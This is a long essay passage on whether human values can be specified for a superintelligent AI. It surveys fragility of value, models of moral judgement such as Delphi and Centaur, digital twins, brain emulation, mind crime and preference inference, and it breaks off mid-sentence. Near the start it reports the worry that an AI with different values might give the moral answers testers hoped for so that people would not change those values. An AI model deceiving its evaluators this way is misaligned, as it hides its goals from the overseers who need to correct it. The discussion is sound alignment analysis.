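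In a later online exchange, one defender of the complexity thesis agreed that value might be complex to specify in an ordinary programming language but simple to specify given everything an AI has observed. In that case, he said, its complexity wouldn't be much of an obstacle. He doubted that language models had shown this yet. His opponent answered that a model able to understand human text so well must understand human concepts, because concepts are just the meanings of words. The defender's underlying worry was that many concepts are close to the right one, and that an AI with a slightly wrong concept could still produce a bad result.

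Yudkowsky calls this the fragility of value. He argues that if an exact specification of a worthwhile life took 1,000 bytes, an AI working from 950 of them might achieve none of the value instead of 95 per cent of it. The missing bytes might be the ones that require somebody to be conscious. Whether an incomplete specification matters depends on how strongly the system optimizes. A model that answers the mother's question can be slightly wrong about partiality and still give decent advice. A superintelligence that searches every possible future for the one GPT-4 would rate highest is likely to find one that GPT-4 rates wrongly, because nobody has been able to check GPT-4's ratings of strange futures.

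Good answers are also weaker evidence of a system's motives when the system is more capable. Sotala points out that an AI with different values might realise that people would change those values if they knew about them, and so give the answers people hoped for during testing. Yudkowsky goes further and says that programmers should be suspicious of an AI that produces correct moral answers from nowhere, because it may have learned to say whatever makes them trust it. Language models were trained on a large part of what humans have written about right and wrong, so it is less surprising that they answer well, but their answers don't show what a more powerful system trained in the same way would try to do.

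## What a detailed model of human psychology would contain

People who want a superintelligence to start from a detailed model of human psychology have different kinds of detail in mind. In the 2009 discussion, Yudkowsky spoke of a detailed picture of how people think, and one commenter wanted a working model of human brains. A working model would have to produce new judgements, while a picture could be just a very long list of them.

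A detailed model of human psychology could describe the choices people make, the moral judgements they state, the mental processes behind those judgements, or the brain mechanisms involved. Researchers have tried to model all four, with very uneven success.

### A refusal on a footbridge

Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Rosa is standing on a footbridge over the track, next to a large man whose body would stop the trolley. She could save the five by pushing him off, but she doesn't.

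A record of choices shows only that Rosa could have pushed the man and didn't. It would look the same if she thought pushing was wrong, feared prison, doubted that he would stop the trolley, or froze. A system that assumed she was noisily rational would infer that she preferred the outcome in which five people die, and that inference may be badly wrong.

If someone asks Rosa afterwards, she may say that pushing him would have been wrong. If she is honest, fear was not the only thing that stopped her. She may add that it would be fine to divert a trolley onto a side track where it would kill one person instead of five. A record of stated judgements contains both verdicts but not the reason they differ, which Rosa may not know herself.

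A model of her mental processes would include that reason. Perhaps her aversion to killing someone with her own hands outweighs her concern for the five. Or perhaps she applies a rule against using one person as a means of saving others. The man on the side track isn't a means, because the five would survive even if he weren't there. Either process would produce both of her verdicts.

The two explanations predict different choices in a new case. Suppose the large man is standing on a trapdoor, and Rosa can drop him in front of the trolley with a switch some distance away. She will probably use the switch if she only objects to killing with her hands, but she will refuse if she follows the rule, because his body still stops the trolley. A model that only matches her past verdicts gives no good basis for predicting which she will do. The trapdoor resembles the side track because both involve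 a switch, but it also resembles the push because both use the man's body. In experiments that Joshua Greene and colleagues published in 2009, people approved of the trapdoor about twice as often as the push, so the physical act seems to matter to many people.

This is the best argument for modelling the process and not just its results. Someone who understands what produces Rosa's verdicts can put the facts of a new case into the model and work out what she would think. But a researcher who wrongly thinks she follows the rule will confidently mispredict her verdict on the trapdoor. The process itself may also give poor answers about things like ten thousand copies of a mind, and even a perfect model would only predict those poor answers accurately.

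The brain's machinery consists of the neurons, connections and chemistry that carry out the process. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported on six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is involved in emotion. These patients approved of acts like the push more often than other people did. A good enough model of Rosa's brain could predict how such damage, and perhaps a sleepless night, would affect her verdict. In principle it would include everything in her brain that contributed to her refusal. But even a complete model wouldn't identify which parts of her brain express her values and which only make her tired, so a system that had one would still have to work that out.

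### Delphi

The best-known model of stated moral judgements is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, starting from an 11-billion-parameter language model already trained on common-sense questions. Delphi rates "helping a friend" as good, but rates helping a friend spread fake news as bad.

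Delphi agreed with the human label on 92.8 per cent of the judgements that the researchers held back from training. GPT-4 agreed on 79.5 per cent, according to the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). Delphi had an advantage in this comparison, because only Delphi was trained on judgements from the same collection.

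Delphi reached 86.9 per cent after training on only a thousandth of the examples, fewer than 2,000, and all the rest added only about six points. This is more evidence that a model which already knows a lot about language and everyday life needs little further data to predict most ordinary verdicts, but much more to gain the last few points.

Delphi's verdicts also change with added details. It labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations to test this. When they added context to a simple situation, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's verdicts. Agreement fell to 74.5 per cent when they also counted how far the verdict moved.

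The public submitted more than four million queries to Delphi and got stranger results. The Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reported that Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children as reasonable, and spending $15,000 or even $15 million as okay. It rated only $15 billion as wasteful. Users also got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers from it quite easily.

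Some critics doubted that the data were about morality at all. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that Delphi called it bad to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice, and told Mormons that they shouldn't drink coffee, which is a religious rule. Jiang and colleagues defend the mixture by citing researchers in moral psychology who argue that there is no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. That may be true of psychology, but most people would want a superintelligence that enforces such norms to treat rudeness very differently from cruelty.

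Jiang and colleagues concluded that a model of judgements needs some principles as well. They built a hybrid that splits a query such as "mass genocide for the greater good" into parts. It collects Delphi's verdict on each part, adds verdicts from ten general rules such as "do not kill", and looks for the final answer that leaves the fewest contradictions. The rules correct the detailed model, as Hanson would want, but the detailed model still supplies most of the verdicts. The researchers took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought ethics should work from both general principles and judgements about particular cases.

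### An elderly mosquito

High scores on moral judgements can be misleading when the test cases look like the training text. In an earlier experiment, GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the model did well because the scenarios used familiar wording. They changed the meaning of 30 scenarios by altering a few words, or sometimes a single letter, and asked people and several language models to rate both versions. The table gives some average ratings, with negative numbers for immoral acts.

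| What the person did | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cut off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Closed the lift on an elderly neighbour | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| Closed the lift on an elderly mosquito | 1.22 | −3.28 |
| Paid debts before buying things for themselves | 2.56 | 3.70 |
| Paid debts before buying food for their children | −0.32 | 3.81 |

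People changed their ratings a great deal, while the model's ratings hardly changed. Schröder and colleagues attribute this to training, which makes a model likely to respond similarly to similar strings of text but doesn't guarantee that it will respond as people do to a new meaning. They also cite a mathematical proof by Iris van Rooij and colleagues that no practical procedure can find, from observations alone, a model that responds like a human to every possible input. The proof still allows for a good but imperfect copy.

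GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model from 2024, and newer models would probably notice the mosquito. The more lasting problem is that the researchers found these errors by asking people for the right answers, and there may be nobody with a settled opinion on the unfamiliar decisions a superintelligence would face.

### Centaur

Centaur is the most general attempt so far to model how people think across many tasks. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected 10.7 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments, and wrote out each session in plain English. They built Centaur by training small additions to Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on these transcripts. They trained it only to predict the participants' responses.

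They kept back a tenth of the participants for testing and scored each model by

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(c_i),$$

where $p(c_i)$ is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made. Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, and the specialised models that psychologists had built for the individual experiments averaged 0.56. In more familiar terms, Centaur typically gave about 64 per cent probability to the response that the person went on to make, against 57 per cent for the specialised models. It beat them in all but one experiment.

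Centaur also did well on some experiments that weren't in its training data. Binz and colleagues tested it on data from an earlier study that had replaced the spaceships in a task's story with magic carpets. They also tested it on a game with three options after training it on games with two options or with more than three. In each case, Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than both Llama and a specialised model. They also report good results in moral decision-making, one of six further kinds of task they tried.

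Musslick (2025) stresses that a model can predict each of a person's responses from the earlier ones and still fail to produce plausible behaviour by itself. To test for this, Binz and colleagues had Centaur complete three experiments using only its own earlier choices rather than a person's. In one, it averaged 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8, and explored unfamiliar options about as much as people did.

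Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, questioned what Centaur had learned. They tested it on four tasks on which it had done especially well. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did when Liu and Ding removed the instructions or replaced them with an order always to choose the letter J. On two of the tasks, it did so even when they deleted everything except the sequence of key presses. They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their responses.

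The test with the letter J is weaker than it looks. The transcript still showed participants pressing other keys, so a good predictor would ignore an instruction that they were not following. Centaur also did better with the original instructions in every comparison, so it was using some of the information that Liu and Ding removed.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this more thoroughly on fourteen smaller models trained on the same data. They kept the layout of each transcript but replaced what participants saw and the feedback they got with generic placeholders. The models then lost about three quarters of what they had learned and performed worse than chance. Centaur-style models therefore seem to use the content of a task, not only the pattern of the responses.

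But Oh and Gobet found the models less reliable on new kinds of experiment. On familiar experiments, all fourteen models beat the best language model without the extra training, but only three did on eighteen new experiments. Adding parameters hardly helped on the familiar experiments, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match one with 70 billion, but it helped a good deal on the new ones. The results on new experiments matter more for a system that would face choices unlike any in its data.

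Critics also question whether Centaur models thinking at all. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it specifies no mechanism. O'Grady (2025), in a news article for *Science*, reports critics' complaints that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. People make some choices because their memory is limited, so a system with a much better memory must reach those choices in another way, even if it predicts them well.

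Centaur is therefore closer to an excellent model of recorded choices than to a model of mental processes. It might predict that Rosa won't push the man, but nobody could inspect it and find her aversion or her rule written down. Psychologists do have theories that specify mechanisms, including the long-running systems ACT-R and Soar, but Oh and Gobet note that these typically need new components for each new type of experiment.

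### Simulations of particular people

Delphi and Centaur learned from large groups of people, while Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to model individuals in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spent about two hours talking with each of 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. The researchers then gave a language model one person's interview and survey answers and told it to respond as that person would.

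They tested the simulations on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of social attitudes, and withheld the participant's answer to each question. In the revised version of the study, simulations given both the interview and the surveys matched the participant's answer 72.8 per cent of the time. People who took the survey again two weeks later matched their earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time. Simulations given only facts such as age, sex, race and politics scored 60.4 per cent, barely better than always choosing the most popular answer.

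Other researchers had already found faults in such models of particular individuals, often called "digital twins". Peng and colleagues reported that twins based on demographic facts often resembled a generic person more than the individual they were meant to represent. Park and colleagues found the same. Their demographic simulations matched a simulation given no information about the person 75 per cent of the time, but matched the actual person only 61 per cent of the time. Simulations based on the interviews and surveys matched the uninformed simulation 64 per cent of the time and the actual person 73 per cent of the time.

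The extra information didn't help with the games. These included the dictator game, where one person decides how much money to share with another, and the prisoner's dilemma. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the group average for everyone did no worse, missing by 0.28. The simulations also tended to choose the option that would earn the most money more often than people did. Even training another model on other participants' choices didn't remove this kind of distortion.

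This is a serious gap for a model of human values, because the games measured how people treat others when they have to give something up. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on those values under different incentives. A simulation of the mother with the tutoring money might reproduce her views on fairness almost perfectly and still be wrong about what she does with her savings. If her views and conduct conflict, a system would have to decide which is better evidence of what she values.

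### The brain itself

A brain emulation would be a computer model that reproduces the activity of a particular brain closely enough to think and behave as its owner does. Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on this goal, and probably fewer than 5,000 including those doing overlapping work in neuroscience, hardware and software.

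Researchers are still far from emulating a human brain. The complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, covers about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. An emulation would also need to include how each neuron responds to its inputs and how the connections change with learning, which a wiring diagram doesn't show.

Neuroscience could still contribute without an emulation. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, covers proposals such as training AI systems on recordings of brain activity, so that they represent the world more as people do. Mineault and colleagues admit that many of these approaches are speculative and need significant advances in both neuroscience and AI. Behavioural data alone may supply some of the same information. Binz and colleagues found that training Centaur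 on people's choices also made its internal activity better at predicting human brain scans, although the training data included no scans.

### Innate drives

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has proposed looking for something much smaller than a whole brain. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts, he divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, which includes the cortex, starts life with almost no knowledge and learns from experience. The smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify directly. These circuits supply innate drives, which make some things feel good and others bad.

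Some of these drives presumably concern other people, because children everywhere come to care about friendship and status. But it is hard to see how genes could build such a drive. Each brain learns its own way to represent a thought like "My friend is disappointed in me", so the genes can't connect a circuit to it in advance.

Thinking about someone else's feelings can give us a faint version of the same feeling. Byrnes's tentative answer is that the innate circuit that handles our own pain and pleasure might also detect these faint copies and respond to them. If the response depends on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, the same circuit could produce both compassion and spite. The rest of human social life would then develop from a few such circuits through years of learning.

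The proposal lies somewhere between Hanson's and Yudkowsky's positions. Let $D$ be the innate drives, $L$ the brain's way of learning, and $E$ everything that a person experiences while growing up. If these together determine the person's adult values $V$, then

$$K(V) \le K(D) + K(L) + K(E) + c.$$

The drives and the learning method can't be very long, because a fertilised egg has to carry them. The human genome contains only about 750 megabytes, and most of it has other uses. The experience could be enormous, but nobody has to write it down, because a child lives through it. So Yudkowsky could be right that adult values are complex even if they come from a compact source. The only short program for human values that he had considered was re-running evolution, and it would be far easier to find and copy the drives.

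However, a compact source of human values is not the same as a compact moral principle. Hanson's formula is at least meant to rank outcomes, but the mother couldn't use a circuit diagram of the hypothalamus to work out whether she may pay for her son's lessons.

Byrnes's circuits are still hypotheses, and even a correct list of drives might not be enough. Slaveholders and abolitionists presumably had much the same innate drives, so a great deal depends on upbringing. An AI's upbringing would be very strange, probably without a body, siblings, or any equals who could refuse to play with it. Designers might also want to leave out spite, but if it comes from the same circuit as compassion, they may not be able to remove it without damaging compassion. They would also be relying on their own moral judgement to choose what to remove.

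### A brain as a definition

In 2012 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to use a model of a brain without first running it. Nick Bostrom discussed the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) gives a short account of it. Designers would describe one person's brain mathematically, in enough detail to determine how that person would respond to anything. They would also specify a simulated environment where the person could spend centuries thinking about what is good. At the end, the person would write down a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome. The AI's goal would be to maximise that function, whatever it turned out to be.

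In symbols, if $B$ is the brain, $E$ the environment and $T$ the time for thinking, the goal is

$$U = \text{output}(B, E, T).$$

This defines $U$ without computing it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares $U$ to the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is an exact number although nobody could count that far. Mathematicians can estimate the number of primes without counting them, and Christiano hoped that a capable AI could make good guesses about $U$ in the same way. The designers would leave the choice of moral principles to the simulated person.

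The main objection is that the definition is only as good as the model of the brain, and any model simplifies. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. Hungry people tend to be less charitable and to think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but people may care about the hungry partly because they know what hunger is like. Whether to include hunger is therefore a moral choice, though it looks like a technical one. The same is true of whose brain to use, what the room contains, and how long the person thinks.

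Nobody could check the results of these choices either. Researchers could compare the model with the real person for an afternoon, but no real person has ever thought about ethics for three hundred years. Suppose that in each simulated year a flaw in the model has a 1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of leading the simulated person to a conclusion that the original would never have reached. The chance that this doesn't happen in three hundred years is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 per cent. A model could therefore pass every year-long test and still have about a 95 per cent chance of going wrong over the full three hundred years.

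That calculation assumes that mistakes are permanent. If the simulated person can notice a bad argument and go back, small flaws may not matter. One conclusion might even be so clearly right that nearly everyone who reflects for long enough reaches it. But if the designers could rely on that, they would hardly need an exact model of a brain. They want one because they suspect that different people would reach different answers.

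### Whose psychology

As a model becomes more detailed, it becomes more specific to particular people. Most of the judgements Delphi learned from were made by educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi classifies eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. Park and colleagues interviewed only American adults, in English, and Christiano's definition uses a single person.

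Averaging over more people solves only part of this problem, since minority views can disappear. In Park's study, the simulated answers to the survey had only about 87 per cent of the spread of the real ones, even when the simulations used both the interviews and the surveys. A system that consulted such simulations would underestimate how much people disagree. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* mentions simulating many brains, or everybody's, and looking for a consensus, which it describes as more democratic. The designers would still have to decide what counts as a consensus.

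Somebody has to choose compact principles too, but anybody can read Hanson's ten words, object to them and propose others. A set of 1.7 million judgements is too long for anyone to read, and most of the people who would have to live with the result contributed none of them.

A faithful model also captures people's cruelty and prejudice. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of the roughly 8,000 sentences. For groups defined by wealth or class, including poor and homeless people, it disagreed with about 6 per cent.

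When the researchers reworded the sentences to say that people *should* have these rights, Delphi disagreed with only 0.2 per cent. Perhaps it had read some of the original sentences as descriptions of the world, where poor people often can't exercise their rights. Jiang and colleagues think it had learned people's aspirations against prejudice along with the prejudice itself. If so, a detailed model of human psychology contains some of what a system would need to separate people's errors from their values, though the system would still have to decide to trust the aspirations.

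### When the model is somebody

One unusual objection to detail is that an exact enough model of a person might be a person. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls wrongs that an AI might commit against minds inside its own computations "mind crime". For example, an AI studying human psychology might simulate enormous numbers of people, expose them to various situations, and delete them when it had learned enough. If the simulated people were conscious, this could be a moral disaster even if nobody outside the computer noticed.

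The AI could do this with good intentions. It might put a copy of Rosa on the footbridge a million times, changing one detail each time, to find out exactly what she objects to. If the copy has experiences, she would watch people die in every run.

Philosophers disagree about whether a simulation could be conscious, and a system that is only trying to learn what people value can't wait for them to agree. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that an AI should run only models that pass a test showing they are definitely not people. The test could fail many harmless models, so it wouldn't need a full theory of consciousness. Nobody has produced such a test for detailed models of human minds.

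The risk is smallest for models built from lists of verdicts, which researchers can already make and which hardly anyone thinks can suffer. It is greatest for brain emulations, which are also the models most likely to get unfamiliar cases right. A good theory of mental processes might avoid this dilemma. If psychologists knew how strong Rosa's aversion to killing with her hands is, a system could work out her answer about the trapdoor without creating anyone who experiences standing on the bridge.

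## Telling human errors from human values

A detailed model of human judgement includes the mistakes people make, so a system that starts from one needs a way to tell those mistakes from human values. Yudkowsky expected an AI to reject human conclusions after finding specific errors in them. Anyone looking for such errors must first decide what a moral judgement can be wrong about.

### The price of a bird

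In the early 1990s the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. The average offer was about $80 in every group, or 4 cents a bird in the first group and 0.04 cents a bird in the third.

Most people who hear about this result feel that something has gone wrong, but they may disagree about what. Someone who believes in a moral truth independent of anyone's opinion can judge the answers against it. If every bird's life has some value and the values add up, 200,000 birds matter a hundred times as much as 2,000, so at most one group offered the right amount. We still wouldn't know whether $80 is too much for 2,000 birds or far too little for 200,000. But the values may not add up. If all that matters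 is whether the species survives, and it was never in danger, the number of birds may be irrelevant.

By another standard, an answer is an error if the person would reject it on reflection. Each participant saw only one number, so nobody contradicted herself. Suppose a researcher shows all three questions to a woman from the third group. She might say that she had pictured a single bird struggling in the oil, hadn't taken in the number, and would like to offer more. In that case, her $80 was a mistake. Or she might say that $80 is what she can spare for birds this year, however many it saves. In that case, it wasn't a mistake. So two people who gave the same answer could differ in whether they made an error.

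Another possible view is that people's present attitudes are the only standard. On this view, the woman can still be wrong about whether the nets work, but if she is willing to pay $80, no further fact could make that amount mistaken. She may also feel that a hundred times as many dead birds is much worse. Her two attitudes then conflict, but neither is mistaken, so a system that discarded one would be changing her values rather than correcting them.

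So a system using the first standard would have to study ethics, one using the second would have to study her, and one using the third would have no moral errors to look for.

### Simplicity and moral truth

Hanson would correct answers like these by looking for the simplest pattern behind them. Zhao, in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, argues that overruling intuitions for the sake of a simpler theory makes sense only if there is a moral truth for the theory to match. He uses "realism" more broadly than most philosophers do, counting anyone who thinks there are moral truths as a realist, even if those truths depend on human minds. Facts about what people would conclude on reflection could therefore count as moral truths, and the third standard is the main one that leaves room for anti-realism in his sense.

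His argument begins with two students who hand in the same essay. They may have written it together, or separately and happened to choose the same words. The first explanation is simpler because it needs only one cause, but people believe it because it makes the match far more likely.

Zhao thinks a single moral principle can earn belief in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people judge ten kinds of act to be wrong, such as injuring someone or breaking a promise. If these are ten unconnected duties, and each act might as easily have turned out permissible, there were $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible patterns. If a single feature makes acts wrong, such as causing suffering, and there are twenty candidates for that feature, there were only twenty. The verdicts then favour the single feature by

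$$\frac{1/20}{1/1{,}024} \approx 51$$

to 1. A poor fit quickly reduces this advantage. If the single principle contradicts one of the ten verdicts, and each verdict has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the advantage falls to about 2 to 1.

Whether the simple theory is still preferable depends on how plausible it seemed beforehand and how much people trust their verdicts. Zhao uses this to explain why realists disagree with one another. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought the basic duties were as self-evident as mathematical axioms, and his list of them was close to common sense. Michael Huemer thinks bias may have produced many of our intuitions and is willing to revise a lot of them.

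The calculation favours simple theories by assuming that someone who believes in separate duties has no idea in advance whether injuring people is wrong. But Zhao's main point doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Every step concerns the probability that a theory matches the facts, so someone who thinks moral judgements only express attitudes can't say that a simpler set of attitudes is more likely to be correct.

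Quasi-realists are anti-realists who hold that moral claims express attitudes but try to keep the ordinary talk of moral truth. Zhao doubts that they can use the argument, because it requires degrees of confidence in moral claims. The strength of disapproval seems to measure how wrong an act is rather than how confident someone is that it is wrong, since people can be quite unsure whether something is a terrible wrong.

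Hanson's argument therefore needs realism in Zhao's broad sense, even if its target is only the shared moral part of what humans want. But the claim that this part is simple is then a guess about human psychology, and the evidence for it isn't encouraging. The Moral Machine researchers needed more than twenty parameters to describe people's quick verdicts about a single kind of car accident, though people might settle on something simpler if they thought for longer.

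### Other reasons to be consistent

Anti-realists may want to make their moral judgements more consistent for reasons unrelated to truth. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, for example, said he wanted to be guided by general principles because he wished to be "whole and interconnected" as a person. The woman who offered $80 might feel the same and decide to make her donations consistent with one another.

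Zhao accepts a preference for simple moral theories as a personal taste, but objects when people use it to judge others. Someone who likes tidy theories shouldn't condemn everybody else for refusing to kill one person to save five, just as one person shouldn't insist on a film when the rest of the group wants to go to the park. This objection is even stronger against a superintelligence that revised everybody's values because its designers liked simple theories. It is much weaker if nearly everyone wants to be consistent. But consistency alone doesn't favour short principles, because a list of a thousand rules can be consistent.

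A more practical reason to prefer simple theories is that they are easier to use. Zhao answers that people make most everyday moral judgements quickly and without effort, while utilitarianism, the standard example of a simple theory, can require enormous calculations. He also sees no way to decide how much agreement with intuition people should give up for a given gain in convenience. Convenience for human users is also a weak reason for a machine to simplify its values.

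People who live together need shared rules, and quick private judgements don't supply them, because two neighbours can each judge effortlessly and still disagree. This is a good anti-realist reason to keep public rules short, but it supports only rules about conduct. A town might agree that officials must never favour their relatives without anyone having to conclude that a mother's wish to favour her son is an error.

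Shelly Kagan offers what could be a moral reason when he rejects moral distinctions that no deeper distinction explains. A principle based on skin colour might fit all of a slaveholder's intuitions about whom to help, but that would not justify it. If people require a deeper explanation for every moral distinction, they will keep only a few basic principles.

Zhao replies that many people accept some unexplained distinctions, such as the one between friends and strangers, even after thinking about them. They are often surer of a particular verdict than of Kagan's test. Most people think drowning someone is worse than failing to save a drowning person, and learning that no deeper principle explains the difference may not change their minds. Kagan's own theory also has to rest on an unexplained distinction, between producing the most good and producing less. The test is therefore useful against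 distinctions people would be embarrassed to defend, but it won't lead them to a single principle. Zhao concludes that if there are no moral truths, philosophers may have to leave most of common-sense morality roughly as it is.

### Mistakes about oneself

In the 2009 discussion under Yudkowsky's post, Roko asked what it could mean to call a moral view mistaken. He imagined deciding to replace equality before the law with equality for everyone except black people. He found the idea of moral error fishy because he assumed that neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky believed in an objective fact that would make this decision an error.

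Another participant answered that a person can be wrong about their own values. Two people can prefer different things and both be right about their own preferences, or give the same answer when only one of them is right. Roko had already allowed that a participant who, at fourteen, had reduced morality to "don't hurt other people" was plausibly wrong even by his own standards.

This answer gives "error" a clear meaning without assuming a moral truth independent of people. It also has the uncomfortable consequence that Roko's imagined racist has made no error about his own values if he would still want unequal laws after learning every relevant fact and thinking carefully. A critic could still call his values bad, but calling them mistaken would require a moral truth that doesn't depend on what he values.

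The participant added that a policy might aim at people's hidden wishes, so that they would come to appreciate it as it unfolded even if they didn't agree to it at first. Roko objected that a policy can change what people want, so their later pleasure doesn't show that they had wanted it all along. A system powerful enough to reshape people's tastes could claim to have found a hidden wish whenever people came to enjoy what it had done.

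### Values that evolution may have distorted

People might also find errors by looking at where their values come from. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) ask what this would mean for AI. Someone making an evolutionary debunking argument claims that natural selection produced some moral belief, that natural selection doesn't track moral truth, and that people therefore have no justification for the belief.

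Dale and Saad compare this to learning that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Some philosophers use this kind of argument against particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the habit of ranking humans above other animals, and others use it against all of morality.

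If such an argument is right about some value, an AI that faithfully learned human values would also learn the distortion. Perhaps compassion hardly responds to the difference between 2,000 birds and 200,000 because it evolved among people who met only a few sufferers at a time. An AI that copied it would be just as indifferent to numbers when making decisions that affected billions.

These arguments are controversial. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, argues that the most prominent ones fail. He defends another kind, which relies on accidents of ancestry. Whales, for example, have horizontal tails because they descend from land mammals that ran by flexing their spines up and down, although horizontal tails are no better than vertical ones for life in the sea. Mogensen thinks people have a reason to doubt any moral beliefs that reflect similar accidents. His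 argument resembles Hanson's distrust of intuitions that arose by historical accident.

Dale and Saad argue that evidence about how our values evolved can count against those values even if moral truth depends on our attitudes, and evolution therefore shaped both. Their example is a person who believes that wasting food is always wrong. Suppose that moral truth is whatever her attitudes would settle into if she knew all the facts, and that she would drop this belief on learning how it evolved. Then evidence about its evolution is evidence that the belief is false. So the second standard doesn't protect people's values from debunking, though the third probably does, because it leaves nothing for the values to be wrong about.

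Designers could try to build an AI that responds to good debunking arguments, but Dale and Saad worry that such an AI might go too far. It could learn that people's prejudice against other species comes from a tribal tendency to favour their own group, and correctly discount it. It might then notice that concern for friends and family has similar origins and discount that too. In the tutoring case, it would tell the mother that her wish to favour her son is a relic and should count for nothing.

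They recommend that an AI err on the side of changing its values too little, because responding well to such arguments couldn't make a dangerous AI safe, while responding badly could make a safe one dangerous. They also suggest giving power to a group of AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only with a high level of agreement, and letting people correct the group's mistakes. This seems sensible for catastrophic errors, but it would do less about the distortions that the AIs copied from us, because people would have to notice distortions they share.

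### Wants, plans and actions

If errors are judged by what a person would conclude on reflection, they are facts about people, so an observer could perhaps discover them. Inverse reinforcement learning is the main attempt to infer people's wants from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer gives a system a reward function, a rule that scores what it does, and the system learns to score well. An inverse method starts with a person's behaviour and tries to work out the reward function behind it.

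Most of these methods treat people as rational or noisily rational. In *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann asked what happens without that assumption. They describe a person with two components. The reward $R$ is what she wants, and the planner $p$ is everything that turns her wants into actions, including her biases and weaknesses. Together they produce her policy $\pi$, which is what she would do in every possible situation:

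$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The observer sees only $\pi$ and must infer $p$ and $R$ from it. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as they can by assuming that the observer already knows the whole policy, so it can predict her behaviour perfectly and would learn nothing by watching her for longer.

Suppose Leila eats a second slice of cake at a party and says on the way home that she wishes she hadn't. A friend would probably explain that she likes cake but cares more about her health, and that she gave in to temptation. Here is that explanation, along with three others that fit just as well.

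| How Leila turns wants into actions | What Leila wants |
|---|---|
| She overrates pleasures that are close at hand | Some cake, but good health more |
| She always picks the best action | To eat the second slice and then say she regrets it |
| She always picks the worst action | Not to eat the second slice, and not to say she regrets it |
| She follows a fixed routine whatever she wants | Nothing |

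The last three explanations fit any behaviour. In the second, the observer gives one point to whatever Leila actually does and none to anything else, so a perfect planner does exactly what she does. The third reverses both the reward and the planner, so that her actual behaviour scores worst and she always seeks the worst score. The fourth writes her behaviour directly into the planner, which then needs no reward.

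The friend's explanation also has an opposite, in which Leila wants to ruin her health and her planner reverses every want before acting on it with the same weakness for temptation. The two reversals cancel out, so she behaves the same way.

What a helper should do depends on which explanation is right. If the friend is right, it should perhaps put the cake away after the first slice. If the second explanation is right, it should serve her another, and if the mirror image is right, it should try to make her ill. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a general result about unknown rewards to show that, whatever the system does, it can't rule out a reward function under which its conduct falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

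*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, compares explanations that predict the same things to two versions of general relativity that agree on every observation. Physicists could use either version because they only want predictions, but a system that is deciding what to do for Leila needs to know which explanation is right.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

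Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann's most surprising claim is that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, the $K$ of description length. Anyone who has Leila's planner and her reward can run one on the other and get her policy, so

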